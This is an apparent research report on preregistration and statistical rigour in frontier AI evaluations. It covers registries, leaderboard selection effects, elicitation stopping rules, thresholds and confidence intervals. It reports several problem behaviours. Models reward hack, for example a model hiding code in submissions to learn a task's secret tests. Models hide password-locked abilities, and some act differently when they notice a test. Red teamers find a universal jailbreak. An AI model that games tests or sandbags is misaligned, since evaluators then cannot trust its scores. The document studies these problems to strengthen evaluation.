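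RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov and colleagues, covers four stages of evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI): design, implementation, execution and documentation. Its suggestions aim at internal validity (whether the result has the cause the testers think it has), external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It treats preregistration as the gold standard at the design stage, but Carro and colleagues, who include Paskov, find that it gives few details on how to preregister. PREP-Eval supplies many of those details. The RAND paper also covers human uplift studies, which PREP-Eval mostly leaves to other protocols.

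### Comparison with SPIRIT

SPIRIT, the medical checklist for trial protocols, has an item on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Blinding also matters when the subject is a model, because the graders are often people who may have a stake in the result. In the GPT-3 study, the researchers judged the final completions themselves, and the reconstructed plan has no entry on whether they knew which ones came from the adversarial prompts. *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the prompts of clinical AI systems, includes blinded scoring, so blinding is workable in AI evaluations. A model can also be "unblinded" if something in the input suggests a test. NAAIMES warns that models may then behave differently, and recommends that evaluators report any sign that a model noticed.

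The table sets six of SPIRIT's items beside the three protocols. The entries for the UK institute reflect its published summary of its checklist.

| SPIRIT item | What a trial protocol must state | PREP-Eval | METR | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Specific objectives, for benefits and harms | Project goal and technical objective, each with success criteria | One objective for all users: measure capability for autonomous harm | One general aim: find the upper limit of a model's abilities |
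| Outcomes | What to measure, how to summarise it, and when | Metrics and estimators, with reasons | Time horizon, with a formula | A baseline for comparison; **gap:** no set measure |
| Sample size | The number and the assumptions behind it | Enough data for the required precision; **gap:** no required calculation | Repeat runs until the interval clears the threshold; **gap:** no minimum number of tasks | A pilot; **gap:** no rule on size |
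| Blinding | Who will not know the treatment, and how | **Gap** | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Analysis | Statistical methods for each main outcome | Types of analysis and treatment of uncertainty; **gap:** no rule for release decisions | Scoring, confidence intervals and checks for faulty results; **gap:** most thresholds left open | Type of analysis, and separate data for tuning and testing |
| Amendments | How the team will announce important changes | Explanation of every deviation in the final report; **gap:** no limits set beforehand | Scrutiny of new tests by independent experts; **gap:** no procedure | Reporting of negative results; **gap:** no rule for changes to the plan |

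## Where could evaluation plans be registered, and who would see them?

A plan kept only on the testers' own computers proves little to anyone else, because the testers can rewrite it after seeing the results. A registry is an archive, run by someone other than the testers, that records when each plan arrived and keeps every later version. It also lists tests whose results were never published, because testers have to register before they know how a test will turn out.

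Outsiders have almost no other way to get that list. A developer can accurately describe every test in its model report and still leave out one that went badly. Carro and colleagues found that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about whether the developers ran other benchmarks without reporting them.

Other fields already have large registries. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries, according to Vaccaro (2026) in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a general archive for researchers, holds more than 100,000 public registrations. Developers of an AI test could register its design before they build it, rather than just before the first run, since their choice of tasks can also affect the results. *Evaluation Cards* has an entry for whether they did so.

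### Twenty-seven private models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented the kind of selection that a registry would expose on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. Developers could test unreleased models there under false names, see the ratings privately, and publish only the model they preferred.

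Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images, which brought its total to 43. Visitors to the main leaderboard could not see any of these models.

Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the winner's rating even if all the models are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

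LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a developer exploits that noise by keeping the higher score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 identical copies each had that standard error, the highest score would be about 22 points above the true rating on average.

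LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. In one passage, Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another they give about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Like LMArena, several of the researchers have an interest in the dispute, because they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

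Some of the gain from testing many variants is real, because the developer can release the best of several different models. A registry would still allow this, but it would show readers that the published score was the best of 27, so that they could discount it.

As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants privately. A model tested this way gets a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes help correct for a variant's lucky early score, but readers still don't learn how many variants were tested. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a few private variants at a time, such as three.

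In a test for a dangerous capability, a developer benefits from a low score, and no new votes come in to correct a score that is too low. The developer could rerun the test on the variant it chose and report the second score, which would remove some of the luck. But if that variant happened to be weak on those specific questions, the rerun would repeat the error.

### Four places to put a plan

| Where the plan goes | Who can read it before the test | What outsiders can check later | Main weakness |
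|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository, such as OSF | Anyone | The date, the plan and every change | It may give away test content |
| Sealed deposit with a fixed opening date | At most the archive's staff | The same, once it opens | Nobody outside can object to a bad plan in time |
| Government institute or third-party evaluator | That organisation | Only what the organisation confirms | The public has to trust it |
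| Published cryptographic fingerprint of a secret plan | Only the testers | Whether a plan released later is the original | The testers may never release it |

The fingerprint relies on a cryptographic commitment. The testers put the plan and a long random number through a function that produces a short string, and publish the string. Later they release the plan and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to see whether the strings match. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists two requirements. The string must reveal nothing about the plan (hiding), and the testers must be unable to match it to a different plan (binding). Without the random number, an outsider who knew everything in the plan except the threshold could try each plausible threshold until the string matched.

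A developer could exploit commitments by publishing 20 strings for 20 plans with different thresholds, running the test, and opening only the plan whose threshold the model stayed under. That plan would pass every check. To prevent this, the registry would have to allow only one entry per test, name the test and the model publicly, and set a date by which the developer must release the plan.

The archive can also seal the test instead of the plan. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that predict fluid flow, the researchers' software opened certain sealed test sets only if they had filed the plan and left it unmodified. They opened each set only once. A government institute could similarly release virology questions only after it had received a plan.

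For dangerous capabilities, the best approach would probably combine a short public entry giving the test, the model and the fingerprint with a full plan held by a government institute or third-party evaluator. Outsiders could then count the tests, and someone independent could object to a weak plan before the developer ran the test. Private deposits already have some recognition under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), where a model report can earn full credit on one criterion if it states whether the developer registered its interpretation of possible results beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

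### Difficulties particular to AI models

An AI developer can run a benchmark in a weekend, so it could secretly test several designs before registering one, which would be much harder with a large drug trial. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Her registration template therefore requires researchers to state how many prompts they tried and which models they tested beforehand. This helps honest researchers, but it relies on them to report their earlier tests truthfully.

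A stronger reply is to register before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* measured how well this works on tasks where the right answer was known. In one task, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers presumed that humans had written them all, so they counted a set-up as producing a false result if it labelled at least 3 per cent as AI. Of 23 false results, 17 disappeared when the researchers used the same set-up on the next model released. In a second task, 32 of 44 disappeared. About a quarter of the false results survived, and with so few cases the true share could be considerably higher.

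The method suits outside researchers because they wait an average of only 14.5 days for the next eligible model. A developer has its own model long before the public does, so it would have to register its evaluation plan before training ends or leave the test questions with an outside body.

Secrecy also protects the test questions. If a public plan contains them, they can end up in the text that developers collect to train the next model. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), before uploading their plan and its supporting files to OSF, researchers scanned them for matches to any question from either task. They found none, and they included a positive control to check that the scan would catch a real match. They also logged each time a person or an AI assistant was exposed to the questions.

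Such a scan catches copied text but can miss a description that reveals what the test covers. If a plan says that the test covers failed cell cultures, a developer could train its model to do badly on that subject. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this risk as a reason to hide test content from developers, who might train a model to underperform or to behave safely only on the tested tasks. A public entry can avoid most of the problem by giving only the number of questions, the scoring rule, the threshold and a fingerprint of the question file.

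An older forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, describes two subtler risks. If a registry leaves out hazardous research, the gaps may show novices where to look. If researchers register a study and never publish it, others may guess that they found something dangerous. The author concluded that the database was probably not worthwhile. These objections are weaker for developers' release tests, because developers already announce that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and an entry for one more such test reveals little.

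The model may also change after the developer registers the plan or after the test. One way to detect this is to take a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could do this for both the weights and the code that runs them. In June 2025 it estimated that the technology was one to four years from being ready. In the certification process described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the developer sees the audit data before committing to a model. A fingerprint taken when the developer commits prevents a later switch, but the developer could already have fitted the model to that data.

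Fingerprints are also too strict for ordinary development, because a harmless correction to the weights changes the fingerprint as much as a month of extra training. A plan should therefore state which changes require a new test, but evaluators have no agreed rule for this. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* considers doing most testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but calls it an open question how similar the two must be.

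### Who has registered evaluations

In the same post, written before its name change in February 2025, the UK institute says that its preparations amount to preregistration. Its staff write the plan before they get the model, as NAAIMES later recommended. The plan covers the background, tasks, scoring, elicitation guidelines and the headline claims they expect to make. Research directors and external advisers give feedback on it. The plan leaves out the final prompts, tools and settings because staff can only tune them once they have the model.

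This approval process is internal, and the institute does not describe depositing its plans anywhere public, so outsiders cannot compare its plans with its reports or count the tests it dropped. The choices it leaves open are also among those that affect scores most.

The most complete public example is a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, which the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model virus production. About half could use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public service for study plans, before participants began. It registered the statistical analysis plan after the trial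 started, but before the analysts learned who was in which group.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the group with AI models achieved, against 6.6 per cent of the other group. Chance could easily explain the difference. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because the main outcome was on record, the team could not present the pooled figure as the main result without anyone noticing, and it labels that analysis as post hoc.

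The paper also discloses that after the trial, but before unblinding, the team cut the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. No one analysing the data knew which group this would favour. Registration did not solve the problem of low completion rates. The team had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

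The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that Active Site also wanted forecasters to register how their estimates of biological risk would change with the result. This is unusual, and it is useful because people can reinterpret a surprising result as easily as testers can reanalyse it. But a trial like this takes too long to guide the decision on a single release. METR (2026) notes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment, and that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks.

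Academic researchers have registered tests of model safety too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered four hypotheses and a statistical model on OSF before data collection, and later published a log of changes that included a different main estimator. The registered plan for the second phase called for fresh data, but the study reused 600 questions from the first phase and did not run the planned statistical tests. The paper discloses these changes, and readers can check them against the registered plan.

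Other researchers don't use an archive. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) recorded its predictions, prompts and pass marks in git, a system programmers use to track changes to files, before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It argues that any tampering would be visible in the history. That holds only if somebody else has an early copy, since the owner of a git history can rewrite it and set its dates.

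No frontier developer is known to have publicly registered a plan for a dangerous-capability test before running it. As of December 2026, there was no dedicated public registry for AI evaluations. Researchers use OSF and AsPredicted, which serve every discipline, but they are rarely required to. *Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI research venues did not require preregistration as of October 2025.

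Two proposals sound like a registry of evaluation plans but have other purposes. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep a database of frontier models, with developers reporting each model before public release. The database would include safety information about the models, but not the tests that developers intend to run. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) calls for a federal body to oversee the companies that audit AI models. The body would accredit auditors, fund them through fees that developers opt into, and assign them to audits so that developers can't pick their own.

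The federation's four main recommendations don't include a registry of test plans. The clearinghouse could add one fairly easily, because it would know about every audit it assigned and could publish the list before the results came in. That list would still omit tests that developers run in-house, unless developers had to register them too.

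## How can confirmatory tests be kept apart from exploratory ones?

Registering a plan is easiest when testers already know exactly what they will run. With a new model they rarely do, because they have to try many prompts, tools and settings to learn which ones bring out its full ability. That search is exploratory, whereas a confirmatory test requires one set-up fixed beforehand. Problems arise when a team reports the best score from its search as a confirmatory result.

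### How much luck a search adds

Suppose a team tries 20 set-ups on a benchmark of 100 items, and the model's true success rate is 50 per cent under every one of them. No set-up is better than any other, but the scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best set-up will score about 59 per cent (50 + 1.87 × 5) and the worst about 41. A single set-up has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 60, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 44 per cent. Most of the inflation comes early in the search. The best of five set-ups already scores about 56 on average, while the best of 100 scores only about 62.5.

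In real searches, luck usually raises the best score by less than this, because a model gets some items right every time and others wrong every time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 100 items followed that pattern under all 20 set-ups, chance would affect only about 33 of them, and the best score would average about 55.

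Some set-ups are better than others. Suppose the true rates of the 20 set-ups also have a standard deviation of five points, the same as the noise. The top-scoring set-up would then score about 63 on average, but its true rate would be about 57. Roughly half of the 13-point gain would be real improvement and half luck, and nobody could separate the two from that score alone.

### Searching on one set of items, confirming on another

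The usual remedy is to score the chosen set-up once, on items that were not used for tuning. In the first example above, the winning set-up would average 50 per cent on the fresh items. In the second, it would average 57 per cent, which includes the real improvement but not the gain from luck. This works better for capability evaluations than limiting the number of set-ups, because the team can still try as many as it likes.

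In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) describes tuning on the same items used for the reported score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It asks evaluators to tune and score on separate items, to record every setting they tried or discarded and why, and to label each log as a debugging, development or final test run. Reviewers can use these labels to check whether the reported score came from the final run.

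Held-out items provide a fresh test only once. If a team dislikes its result, changes the prompt and tries the same items again, it has started a new search, and after 20 rounds it will be back at 59 per cent. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of a system that writes personalised content, prohibited researchers who had seen the formal dataset from using it to tune a later version and then presenting it again as independent evidence. The researchers also limited the number of changes to the system and kept all the failed attempts.

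That rule would be expensive for tests of dangerous capabilities, because specialists have to write the questions and each failed confirmation uses up a set. Researchers can sometimes use a new model instead of new questions. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* counted only the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test. It labelled the results on the next five models exploratory, even though the same settings had been fixed for all six. This prevented the researchers from choosing the most flattering of the six results as their main one.

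For its own measurements, METR chooses a harness and fixes faults on a small development set, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. In principle this takes a day, but it usually takes one or two weeks because software breaks or tasks need repairs.

Making those repairs during a confirmatory test looks like more searching. METR (2024) addresses this in its guidelines on elicitation by sorting failures by cause. If a model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions, the failure is "spurious" and testers should correct it even during the final test. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, testers may work on the problem with the development tasks but must count any remaining failures in the final score. METR also describes trade-offs, such as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it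 runs out of budget. Testers may fix these during the final test or only on the development tasks, but they must choose before the final test begins.

An outside reviewer can then read the failed runs and check whether the testers followed the rules. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it called them reasoned guesses. The permitted repairs can only raise the score, which makes sense when a developer is trying to show that a danger is absent, but would bias the result in the developer's favor if it were claiming that its model is the best at programming.

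A large gap between the development and test scores can mean that the testers overfitted the set-up to the development tasks. METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version to see whether the tuning has made the agent worse at other tasks. Such overfitting produces a falsely reassuring result in a dangerous-capability test.

### Stopping the search too soon

Testing on fresh items corrects for choosing a prompt that scored well by chance, but it doesn't show whether the developer tried hard enough to find a good one. A developer could register one plain prompt, run it on unused items and report a reassuringly low score. The statistics would be valid, but the model might have done much better with another week of work.

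*The Elicitation Game* illustrates how much a short search can miss. The researchers trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions. But on a programming task, the best-hidden abilities appeared only after further training, so a team that stopped at prompting would have recorded them as absent. Ordinary models haven't been trained to hide abilities this way, so the experiment can't show how often developers miss one in practice.

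A small computing budget can have the same effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. A lower bound that falls below a danger threshold cannot rule the danger out, because the model's real ability may be above the threshold.

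A plan can limit this bias by stating when the search may end. METR's guidelines let testers stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. A numerical rule would be easier to check. For example, testers might have to continue until three rounds in a row each add less than two points to the development score. If a model scored 45, 52, 57 and 61 per cent in successive rounds and the rule-out threshold were 60, a team without a stopping rule could finish after the third round and declare the model safe. The rule would require a fourth round, because the third added five points.

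How long testers should continue also depends on which attackers they are worried about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in expertise, skill at elicitation and how much computing power they can afford. A plan could therefore match the testers' effort to the attacker in the threat model, but should allow a margin for cheaper computing and better techniques after release.

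*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a much tougher rule. Regulators would require developers to state and justify the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and to halt development if they could not justify it. The paper also argues that developers cannot yet justify many of the assumptions behind their evaluations, so a strict regulator might have to stop a lot of work.

METR asks for less, though it says that ideally a second team would try to beat the testers' score. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a model with a password-locked ability. If the testers can't find an ability that was deliberately put there, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that it isn't there.

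### Thresholds and falsification conditions

A rule-in threshold, the counterpart of a rule-out threshold, is a score above which evaluators will treat the capability as present. A single test may support only one of the two.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates this with an imaginary model report on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer has registered that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. Novices with undergraduate science training score 60 per cent, and multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower is very unlikely to have the skill. A score of 60 per cent or more would be only minor evidence of the skill and would lead to further testing. The developer also acknowledges that about 30 per cent of the questions cover techniques that most misuse would probably not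 require.

The threshold needs a fixed set-up and a fixed number of attempts to go with it. On a 100-item version of this test, a model with a true success rate of 65 per cent would score below 60 about one time in eight. If the developer ran five equally good set-ups and reported the lowest score, the model would pass about half the time. (METR's requirement that the whole confidence interval be below the threshold would make a lucky pass rarer.)

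If the model in the example scores 64, the developer could carry out the promised further testing but keep adding tests until one gives a reassuring result, then base its conclusion on that test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore also asks for "falsification" conditions, which are results that would show the report's overall conclusion is wrong, and for a statement of whether the developer registered them in advance. These conditions can cover several evaluations together, whereas a threshold applies to a single test. The developer in the example might write that it will abandon its conclusion if the model reaches 60 per cent and novices with access to it also outperform a control group in a laboratory. A condition like that would have been useful for Anthropic's virology results, where three kinds of test supported different conclusions.

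A binding threshold commits the developer to an action, such as adding safeguards, whatever the other evidence suggests. An indicative threshold only calls for a closer look, as when Anthropic flags a virology score of 0.221 or more as notable. If a developer sees a score first and then explains why it is tolerable, the explanation may be correct, but it is exploratory and should be labelled that way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to state whether they set their ranges before or after the run, and to say so if a test is not central to the safety assessment. Without those statements, a reader who sees a score of 58 beside a threshold of 60 cannot tell whether any score would have counted as a failure.

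People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that everyone knew about beforehand. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To prevent such disputes, a plan has to specify which measurements will determine whether a threshold has been crossed, or at least who will decide.

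### How a scoring rule halved GPT-5.4's result

In April 2026 METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its published time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a flaw in the task or the scoring without doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, as OpenAI recounts in its playbook.

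The decision also affected how GPT-5.4 compared with its rivals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would have ranked slightly ahead with a horizon of 13 hours, but its 6-hour horizon was only half as long as that of Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither ranking was secure.

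METR's results for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended even more on the scoring rule. METR (2026) published the estimate under three different rules:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
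| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it has not done. Counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Leaving the runs out, in this case, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

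Under METR's 2024 guidelines, testers must not use their discretion over excluded or repeated runs to lower the total score, and a significant fall after such changes is evidence of gaming. GPT-5.4's fall from 13 hours to 6 fits that description. METR had a good reason for the change, and as an outside evaluator it had no model to sell, but a developer testing its own model could use the same reason to discard real successes. The guidelines require specific evidence of memorisation before testers exclude a task on which a model did well, and it would make sense to require equally specific evidence of cheating.

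A plan could have settled several of these questions before the first run. It could define cheating the way METR does for its tasks, as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. It could also state how to score such runs, who will review them, and how many reviewers must agree. *Evaluation Cards* similarly asks whether evaluation developers set their criteria for excluding tasks in advance or fitted the explanation to the results.

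The plan could also require testers to report the result under every reasonable scoring rule and to use the highest figure if the results fall on both sides of a danger threshold. This very cautious approach would have meant using a figure of more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. METR instead used the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This was a sensible fallback, but a plan should name the fallback beforehand, because otherwise testers can choose the one they like best.

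Repairing the task would be better than any scoring rule. METR's 2024 guidelines already treat a bug in a task as a spurious failure, which testers may fix before rerunning the task. If the plan extended this to bugs that help the model, testers would close the loophole and find out whether the model could do the task without it. This takes time, and the model may find another loophole, so the plan would need a limit on reruns and a default score if that limit is reached.

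A plan written in advance could not have listed the specific exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Reviewers have to recognise such tricks and decide whether an unusual solution is cheating or just clever. They could make that decision without knowing which model produced the run or how their verdict would change the estimate.

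The scoring rule hardly matters for some models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a reward-hacking test in a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The rates on METR's tasks could be quite different, but if a model cheats in more than half of its runs, an evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after the test can largely determine the result.

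How cheating is treated is only one of the choices that affect a time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. These choices therefore matter less to a forecaster interested in the trend than to a developer comparing one model with a fixed limit.

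A plan could specify in advance how to treat the times humans take on tasks, but it would not prevent mistakes. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical method that had affected its published measurements. If the original method is on record, readers can see that such a change corrects an error and check which way it moved the results.

### Where red teaming fits

The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran automated tests before red teaming a model and used the results to decide where the experts should look. Red teaming gets much of its value from experts following unexpected leads, which they couldn't do if a plan fixed every prompt. The NAAIMES guide excludes red teaming from its scope.

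Some exploratory findings are conclusive. The institute's red teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got harmful answers across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. If another team can repeat the attack, no registered plan is needed to show that it exists. But if the red teamers had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the safeguards were sound, since another team might still have found a jailbreak.

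Vaccaro's registration template also requires researchers to declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which generate one, and to report each under that label. A red-teaming report could likewise label a jailbreak as an exploratory finding and state how many experts took part, how long they worked, what access they had, and how often the attack succeeded when they repeated it. It should also mention the approaches that failed.

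The developer can then design a confirmatory test from the finding. Suppose it changes the safeguards and wants to claim that the jailbreak no longer works. It would write down the exact attack, prepare harmful requests that the red teamers had not used, set the highest acceptable success rate, and then test the new version. A pass would support a claim only about that attack, so the red teamers would still have to look for variations that get through.

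## How many items and runs are enough, and what should the analysis plan say?

If a developer retests a patched jailbreak on 20 new harmful requests and the attack fails every time, it could still work on about one request in seven, because 20 is a small sample. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem, but testers can calculate how serious it is before they run anything. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts the standard formulas to language models, and later research addresses cases where those formulas are less reliable, such as very small benchmarks.

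### The standard error of a score

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger collection of possible items. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true success rate. If a model attempts n unrelated items once each and gets a share p of them right, then

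SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95 per cent confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025 on 33 questions about biological weapons, written by biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte. The result would have counted as alarming if the model had matched or beaten experts on more than 80 per cent of the questions, meaning at least 27. For a score of 80 per cent,

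SE = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 33) ≈ 0.070

so the interval runs from about 66 to 94 per cent. A model with a true rate of 85 per cent would get 26 or fewer, and so miss the threshold, about 22 per cent of the time.

Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33 questions, or 52 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 34 to 69 per cent. The whole interval is below the threshold, so 33 questions were enough to conclude that Opus 4 fell short of it. They were far too few to compare Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did better than the experts on 18. Readers often have to calculate such intervals themselves. For example, Reed and colleagues found no labelled confidence intervals for the virology test in the reports on Opus 4 and o3.

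Anthropic's threshold counts questions on which the model matched the experts, but the published score counts those it answered "better than experts". The difference may be loose wording. But if the model tied with the experts on any questions, the score to compare with the threshold would be higher than 17, so an analysis plan should state how to count ties.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many items. A margin of error of 5 percentage points either side of a 50 per cent score requires about 385 items.

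For small benchmarks, the simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that, with 100 items, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed score. For a score of 80 per cent on 33 items, the Wilson interval runs from about 64 to 90 per cent. Common statistical software calculates the Wilson interval, so there is little reason to use the simple formula.

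### When every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds

The simple formula breaks down completely when a model never succeeds. With p = 0 the standard error is also 0, which would mean that the testers were certain. A better method is to ask how high the true success rate r could be without making a run of failures very unlikely. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper bound of

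r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In the test of designing viral DNA that evades screening, Opus 4 failed with all ten pathogens. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent on similar pathogens. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts would lower the bound to 3 per cent. The guarantee that Apollo Research mentioned, of a bad outcome less than once in 10,000 uses, would take about 30,000 trials without a bad outcome.

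Even a bound of 3 per cent may not be reassuring. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most in hacking, where attackers can see whether an attempt worked and easily try again. The number of attempts in a test should therefore depend on how many a real attacker could make.

When every run succeeds, the true success rate has a similar lower bound. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. That result gives a lower bound of 78 per cent on its true success rate on that network.

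EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The lower bound on its success rate is 76 per cent if testers leave out the lost run and 66 per cent if they count it as a failure. The model is dangerous either way, but if a result were closer to a threshold, one lost run could decide the outcome.

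All of these runs attacked the same network, so they are good evidence about that network but provide no statistical estimate of how the models would perform against other networks.

### Repeated runs and NIST's two kinds of accuracy

METR's protocol acknowledges that repeated runs do not make up for a shortage of tasks. Miller's formula shows how much they help by splitting the uncertainty into two parts:

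SE² = (V + W/K) / n

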